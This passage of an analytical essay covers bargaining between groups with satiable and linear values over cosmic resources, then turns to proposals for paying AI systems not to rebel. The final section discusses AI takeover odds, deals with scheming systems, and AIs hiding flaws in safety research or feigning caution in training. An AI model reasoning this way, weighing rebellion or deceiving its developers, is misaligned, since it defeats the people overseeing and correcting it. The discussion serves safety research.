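It's also unclear whether a model's stated preferences predict what it would work for. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found some connection. It estimated how much each model valued various outcomes, then asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option they were estimated to value most more than 60% of the time, and smaller models did so less often.

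Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found no such connection with effort. They asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and fitted a ranking to each model's choices. The rankings were coherent and predicted, on average, 94% of choices not used to fit them. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. The researchers told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was either high or low in that model's ranking.

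A panel of other language models judged 8,400 pairs of entries without knowing what the prompts had promised. Excluding ties, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from chance. Entries written with an explicit appeal for effort in the prompt won 76.8% of the time, so the models were able to write better. Entries were worse when the prompt promised to fund something generally harmful, winning 40.5% of the time against entries from a prompt that mentioned no sponsor.

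A model may not have believed that a sponsor existed, so the result doesn't prove that preferences never motivate models. But it shows that a consistent ranking of outcomes is weak evidence that a model would gather resources to bring about the outcomes it ranks highest. The study also compared different outcomes rather than different amounts of the same outcome, so it provides little evidence about whether the models' values level off.

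To find out whether an AI model's values are satiable, researchers would have to offer it far more than it could use for ordinary purposes and see whether it still took risks, or worked harder, to get more. Results for one model might not apply to another, because developers can influence this through the kind of training that Thornley and MacAskill recommend. That training would have to cover every goal the model has, because a single insatiable goal makes the whole model insatiable.

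## Can linear and satiable values both be nearly fulfilled through trade?

Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a smaller group are total utilitarians. Forethought describes an arrangement that would give both groups nearly everything they want. The majority builds its utopia in the Milky Way, and the utilitarians get every other reachable galaxy.

For example, suppose each group starts with half of the 20 billion galaxies, and the common-sense group has the bounded value from the earlier examples, with $a$ equal to one galaxy.

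| Galaxies the common-sense group keeps | Its fulfilment | The utilitarians' fulfilment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion (no trade) | Practically 1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.999999998 | 0.999999999 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.99999999975 |
| 1 (the Milky Way) | 0.63 | 0.99999999995 |

At this satiation level, the other group needs more than the Milky Way, but 20 galaxies are plenty. If a single solar system is enough for the utopia, as Moorhouse and MacAskill suppose, the Milky Way is billions of times more than the group needs. Either way, the utilitarians can double their fulfilment while the other group gives up almost nothing. If the utilitarians had started with 1%, their fulfilment would have risen a hundredfold.

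### What a satisfied group might still want

The common-sense group has no obvious reason to agree to this. It already has practically everything it wants, and the utilitarians can't compensate it with galaxies, because it has more than it can use. If its value has a threshold, it is indifferent between keeping its surplus and giving it away. With the smooth bounded value, going from 10 billion galaxies to 20 galaxies lowers its fulfilment by about two billionths, so a tiny benefit would be enough, but that benefit has to be something other than more resources.

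One group may value a particular place more than the other does. Suppose the original division gave each group half of every galaxy, and the common-sense group cares only about the Milky Way because its history is there. If $a$ is a quarter of the Milky Way, owning half of it provides 0.88 of the value of owning it all. The utilitarians can offer their half of the Milky Way for the common-sense group's half of all the other galaxies, giving up half a galaxy and receiving about 10 billion galaxies' worth. Forethought expects such differences in taste to survive in a very advanced society. Some groups might want rocky planets at the right distance from their star, and others might want to preserve beautiful regions.

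Groups can also trade early resources for late ones. If the common-sense group wants to help people who are alive today, it needs wealth and medicine soon, while the utilitarians may not mind when they receive their galaxies. If each group has half of the world's present income and the utilitarians hand over four fifths of theirs, the other group's income rises by 80%. In return, the utilitarians can ask for galaxies that will take a billion years to reach. Patient groups might gain control of the future much faster through trades like this than by saving more than others do.

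Safety may be worth even more to a satisfied group, since extinction is one of the few ways it can still lose. As in the earlier case of a reckless project, it could give up some resources to remove the danger. Suppose a project would raise the utilitarians' share from 50% to 52% but had a 1% chance of destroying the world. The common-sense group could stop it by giving the utilitarians 1.5% of all resources, or 300 million galaxies, which it would hardly miss.

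Insurance is useful mainly to small satiable groups. Even an extremely advanced society might not know whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. If a satiable group owns ten galaxies in one region and there is a 10% chance that aliens hold them all, its expected fulfilment is 0.9. A linear group could trade it five nearby galaxies, known to be empty, for those ten. The satiable group's fulfilment would rise to 0.993, and the linear group would gain an average of nine galaxies for the five it gave up. A satiable group with 10 billion galaxies spread across the universe doesn't need this protection.

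Finally, the utilitarians could promise to use the galaxies in ways that the seller approves of. People with common-sense values usually don't want great suffering anywhere, including in galaxies they have sold. Utilitarians could agree to prevent it without giving up much, because they don't want suffering either. Forethought makes a similar point about digital minds: a minority that cares about them could compensate an indifferent majority for treating them better, as long as better treatment requires little sacrifice from the majority.

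After the sale, a group that keeps 20 galaxies out of 20 billion is too weak to enforce the agreement. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that the buyer will later take those 20 as well, selling lowers its expected fulfilment by 1%, which is millions of times more than it loses by giving up the surplus itself. Forethought suggests that superintelligent AI could make contracts that nobody can break. The Milky Way arrangement depends on such contracts or something similar, because without them a satiable group has a good reason to keep galaxies it will never use.

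### When both groups have linear values

Two linear groups can't make the same bargain, because each wants everything the other has. If each holds half of all resources and uses its half alone, each has a fulfilment of 0.5. To do better, they need a use of resources that both value.

Suppose a galaxy put to some joint use gives group A a fraction $e_A$ of the value that A's favourite use would give it, and gives group B a fraction $e_B$ of the value of B's favourite use. Producing the same amounts of value separately would take $e_A + e_B$ galaxies. The joint use therefore saves resources only if

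$$e_A + e_B > 1$$

If two groups have equal resources, a compromise that serves both equally well is worthwhile only if it is more than half as good for each as that group's favourite use. Forethought gives the example of hedonists, who care only about bliss, and people who care mainly about wisdom, who might agree to create a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. If such a society achieved 0.9 of what each group could get from the same resources, building it everywhere would raise both groups from 0.5 to 0.9. If it achieved only 0.3 for each, both groups would do better using their own halves separately.

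Joint use can also help when it serves one group much better than the other. With $e_A = 0.9$ and $e_B = 0.3$, the groups could put half of the galaxies to joint use, give a tenth to A and give the remaining four tenths to B. Each group's fulfilment would then be 0.55.

Forethought thinks large gains from trade between people with linear views are unlikely, because the most efficient way to produce value may be very specific and differ between views. Someone who wants the most bliss per unit of energy might want matter in a different precise arrangement from someone who wants the most wisdom. A mixture could then be worth almost nothing to either of them. This argument depends on the claim that the best uses of resources are many times better than ordinary good ones, and the evidence for that claim is weak.

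Similar values don't necessarily make a bargain easier. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob both care about worship but serve different gods, while Claudia cares about the environment. Annie and Bob have more in common with each other, but nobody can worship both gods in the same act. Either of them might gain more from trading with Claudia, perhaps by building temples without clearing forest.

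Linear groups can still gain from trade if different resources are useful to them. Suppose half of the galaxies are three times as useful to A as the other half, and the reverse is true for B. If each group received a random half of the galaxies, its fulfilment would be 0.5. If each received the half more useful to it, its fulfilment would be 0.75. But if galaxies are mostly alike, or if both groups prefer the same ones, the groups gain little by trading.

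Forethought calls two views *resource-compatible* if the same resources can satisfy both almost fully. A view that values bliss and one that values wisdom might be compatible because one society can provide both. Common-sense and utilitarian views are compatible because the common-sense view needs so few resources. A linear altruist can therefore gain much from trading with satiable neighbours and perhaps little from trading with other linear ones, so its gains depend on how many of its neighbours are linear.

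Forethought's rough guess about the number of altruists implies that if one person in 100 is altruistic when groups bargain, altruists are about a tenth of everyone with roughly linear preferences. Suppose that everyone starts with an equal share, that all the altruists are linear, and that satiable people sell their whole surplus to linear buyers in proportion to what the buyers already own. The altruists' share then rises from 1% to 10%. The remaining 90% goes to other linear people, who want things like endless shrines or a collection of galaxies. If only one person in 1,000 is altruistic, the altruists' share rises from 0.1% to 1%. Trade with satiable people multiplies the altruists' fulfilment by ten in both cases, but they still miss most of what is possible by their standards unless they can also find uses of resources that both they and other linear groups value highly.

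### Moral trade on a smaller scale

People already trade for moral reasons. Someone can buy a caged bird to set it free, or buy a piece of the Amazon to stop others from clearing it. In an example from Forethought, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about littering. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world has improved.

Tomasik quotes a proposal that Toby Ord made in 2008 for charities that work against each other. If one side of the gun control debate has $10 million and the other has $8 million, each could give $8 million to a cause that both support, such as aid to poor countries. The larger side would still have $2 million more than the other for campaigning, and aid would receive $16 million. Ord later wrote about such bargains in the paper *Moral Trade* (2015).

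Tomasik had heard of couples who both stay at home on election day because their votes would cancel out, but not of any organisation that did this for donations. He suggests several reasons. Each side may overestimate how much it achieves per dollar, and a less effective side may not want to admit it by accepting a worse exchange rate. The work of opposing organisations also doesn't cancel out exactly, since Planned Parenthood, for example, provides medical services as well as campaigning for abortion rights. And some donors may want to show which side they are on more than they want to change policy. Better forecasts might reduce the overestimates but wouldn't affect this wish to be seen taking a side.

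Some people also refuse to put a price on certain values. Tomasik notes that offering people money to compromise on something sacred tends to make them less willing to do so. They are more willing if they receive something else they hold sacred. A group that regards the night sky as sacred might therefore refuse to trade its galaxies for any amount of wealth, but agree to trade them for the permanent protection of Earth's wilderness.

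### The rule and the date

If a bargain can make both groups better off, they still have to divide the gain. The mathematician John Nash proposed that they choose the outcome with the greatest product of their gains, measuring each group's gain from what it would get without an agreement. The rule works even though the groups have no common unit of value.

The result depends heavily on what happens without an agreement. Suppose a satiable group with $a$ equal to one galaxy bargains with a linear group over 20 billion galaxies, and neither gets anything if they fail to agree. If the satiable group receives $x$ galaxies, Nash's rule maximises

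$$(1 - e^{-x})(20\text{ billion} - x)$$

At the maximum, the satiable group gets about 24 galaxies, which give it practically everything it wants, and the linear group gets the rest. But if each group keeps half when talks fail, the satiable group starts out satisfied, and the linear group has to offer something like the safety or location described above in exchange for the surplus.

Other rules could prevent the bargain. Forethought warns that under majority rule, people might ban something that matters little to them but a great deal to a minority. If 51% of voters find the utilitarians' projects distasteful and forbid them everywhere, the utilitarians get nothing, even though both sides would have preferred the Milky Way arrangement.

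Timing also matters. Forethought points out that people with both satiable and linear wants might be easy to satisfy if they bargained now, but not once they were very rich. Suppose someone's satiable wants are worth 1 in total and can be met with a tiny fraction of all resources, while owning all the galaxies would be worth another 0.1. If this person gets a fraction $y$ of the galaxies, a utilitarian bargaining partner gets $1 - y$.

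| | Product under Nash's rule | Fraction of galaxies the person gets | The person's fulfilment | The utilitarian's fulfilment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now, while the person's satiable wants depend on the deal | $(1 + 0.1y)(1 - y)$ | 0 | 0.91 | 1 |
| Later, when the person has met those wants anyway | $0.1y(1 - y)$ | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.5 |

The person's values are the same in both rows. In an early bargain, a comfortable life is such a large gain for the person that the rule gives all the galaxies to the utilitarian. Later, only the galaxies are left to bargain over, so the two divide them equally. This difference disappears if the person's linear wants are large from the beginning. If the person valued all the galaxies together at 20,000, as in an earlier example, instead of 0.1, Nash's rule would give the person almost exactly half of them in both cases.

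A linear group may therefore do better to bargain early with people whose wants are still mostly satiable. But if its power is growing, it has a reason to wait, because a settlement tends to reflect each side's chance of winning a fight. Tomasik compares this to a young company deciding whether to sell itself. Groupon turned down a $5.75 billion offer from Google in 2010, and two years later its market value was lower than the offer. Tomasik expects the movement against wild-animal suffering to grow, so he wouldn't settle early for small concessions, but he recognises that waiting could turn out badly.

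If groups wait to bargain until they have spread into space, distance will make bargaining very slow. Tomasik imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, which is 110 million light years across. Messages from its edge would take 55 million years to arrive, and decisions would take as long to get back. Ignoring the expansion of space, he calculates that there would be time for about 10,000 exchanges in a trillion years. If clusters lose contact after 150 billion years, as Ord estimates, there would be time for fewer than 1,400.

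Distant parties would also find it hard to check that others were keeping their promises, since a group that broke an agreement could destroy the inspectors. Tomasik thinks an agreement would be easiest to reach before the first probes leave. The groups could divide the universe into regions, or send the same mixture of groups everywhere so they could watch one another. But any agreement made at the start would have to bind AI systems that keep learning for billions of years, and he doubts that their goals would stay the same.

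### Threats

The outcome of a bargain depends on what would happen without one, so a group can gain by making that alternative worse. In one of Christiano's examples, a group with 1% of all resources threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half.

Suppose the other 99% belongs to a single linear group. If it gives in, its fulfilment is 0.5. If it refuses, its fulfilment is 0.99 if the threat is a bluff and 0 if it isn't. It should therefore give in if it thinks the threat has more than a 49.5% chance of being real. A satiable group in the same position should give in even if that chance is one in a million, since half the universe is still far more than it needs.

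Satiable groups are therefore easy to extort. Giving in once does them little harm, but it invites more demands. A group that began with 20 billion galaxies and gave up half of what remained each time would have fewer than five left after 32 demands. To prevent this, it would have to convince others that it would never give in, which is difficult when giving in once is so clearly in its interest.

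A linear group with 1% of resources also has more reason than a satiable one to make such a threat, just as it has more reason to try to seize everything.

Threats can also exploit a person's particular moral concerns. In an example from Forethought, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat many animals unless he gives her resources. If he agrees, she spends them on things he considers worthless, and if he refuses, the animals suffer. Either way, he would probably prefer that Alice had never existed, whereas he wouldn't feel that way about someone who sells him a caged bird. Threats can be hard to distinguish from ordinary offers. The utilitarians who accept payment for cancelling a dangerous project are making an offer if they would otherwise have carried it out, but a threat if they invented it to get the payment.

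The damage from an executed threat depends on how a view combines good and bad things, as does the damage from any other bad use of resources. Suppose executed threats make 0.1% of all galaxies as bad as a good galaxy is good, and all the others are good. This future is worth 0.998 on a linear view that weighs good and bad things equally, practically 1 on a bounded view with a joint limit, and practically 0 on a bounded view with separate limits of 1 for good things and −1 for bad things. It is also worth about 0 on a linear view that weighs bad things 1,000 times as heavily as good ones.

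Forethought therefore thinks that trade would probably lead to a mostly great future on bounded views that combine good and bad and don't weigh the bad very heavily. On most of the other views it considers, even a few executed threats could destroy much of the future's value. If people could prevent threats, only those with linear views would still have trouble getting what they want through trade. Forethought admits that it hasn't studied threats closely, and there is little public work on them, partly because spreading ideas about threats might encourage people to make them. It reasonably suggests that preventing threats is worth giving up a lot, but it doesn't show how to prevent them. Some groups expect to gain from making threats, and they might not accept a legal system that forbids threats.

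### Paying AI systems not to rebel

Bargains with satiable agents are most useful when those agents are dangerous and have little to start with. An unaligned AI system, for example, may consider rebelling because it can't otherwise pursue its goals. Thornley and MacAskill calculate that developers would have to offer more than half of the universe to a system with linear values and a 50% chance of taking over, even if it fully trusted them. If it thought there was only a 51% chance that they would keep their promise, they would have to offer about 98%.

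They propose training AI systems to value resources according to the bounded formula used above, with $a$ equal to $100. Suppose such a system has a 50% chance of taking over, and a 51% chance of receiving a payment of $x$ dollars if it cooperates. It prefers to cooperate if

$$0.51\,(1 - e^{-x/100}) > 0.5$$

A payment of about $394 is enough, which equals a wage of about 10 cents a day if the system discounts future income at 10% a year. The method still works if training makes the system much less cautious than intended. With $a$ equal to $1 million, the payment is about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, and a highly capable AI's work would probably be worth more than that. If $a$ is too small, however, the system might steal $10 that it is almost certain to get rather than wait for a larger payment that might not come.

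If the system thinks a successful rebellion is at least as likely as payment, no sum of money can make the deal work. These deals therefore suit systems that aren't yet sure they could win. Thornley and MacAskill draw on earlier proposals for deals with such systems, including *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris. Developers could pay these systems to reveal their real goals, or to help make later, more powerful systems safe. The developers would need a record of keeping their promises, which is much easier to build with small payments than with offers of half a universe.

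Alex Mallen suggests a related approach in *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026). If an AI system has an unintended preference that takes few resources to satisfy, developers could satisfy it, which might free the system to concentrate on safety work that people find hard to check. Mallen would still prefer to avoid unintended preferences.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that paying weaker systems would remove useful warnings, since the first AI to rebel would then be one that nobody could stop. The reply was that a system could be paid to give convincing evidence of its bad intentions, without the damage of a real attack. In an online discussion with Thornley and MacAskill's critics, one commenter doubted this, because people would take a failed takeover far more seriously than complicated evidence from a laboratory. Thornley answered that a system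 would need perhaps a 1% chance of success before it tried, which is a large risk to accept for a warning. He added that sceptics could test a paid system by giving it money, telling it to donate the money to a charity, and watching what it did.

The commenter's point about evidence seems right, but it isn't a strong reason to prefer AI systems that might attempt a takeover. A more serious worry is that developers might not want to use a system that had revealed bad intentions. They might keep retraining it until it stopped accepting deals, and end up with one that had the same intentions but hid them better.

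Another reader asked Thornley and MacAskill whether rewarding systems for confessing would encourage them to develop bad goals to confess. They replied that developers pay the system first and then learn about its goals from how it spends the money, so a system with good goals receives as much as one with bad goals.

Payment also works poorly if nobody can judge the work. An AI system might produce safety research that looks good but contains a hidden flaw, and still collect its wage. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying a bonus later, once people can evaluate the research. With a five-year delay, the $394 would become about $633. The bonus helps only if the system expects its employers to survive, remember the promise and eventually discover any flaw.

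The largest uncertainty is whether the training would keep a system cautious when it had a real chance to take over the world. Developers can't safely test this, though they can offer a model gambles over hundreds or thousands of dollars. Thornley and MacAskill report that in their group's first experiments, caution learned with small stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to descriptions of enormous ones. But those models had only about eight billion parameters, and their choices about a hypothetical takeover are weak evidence of what a much more capable system would do with a real opportunity. A system with linear goals might also pretend to be cautious during training. Thornley and MacAskill hope to instil caution before a system can pretend, and they recommend the training as a protection alongside efforts to give AI systems good goals.
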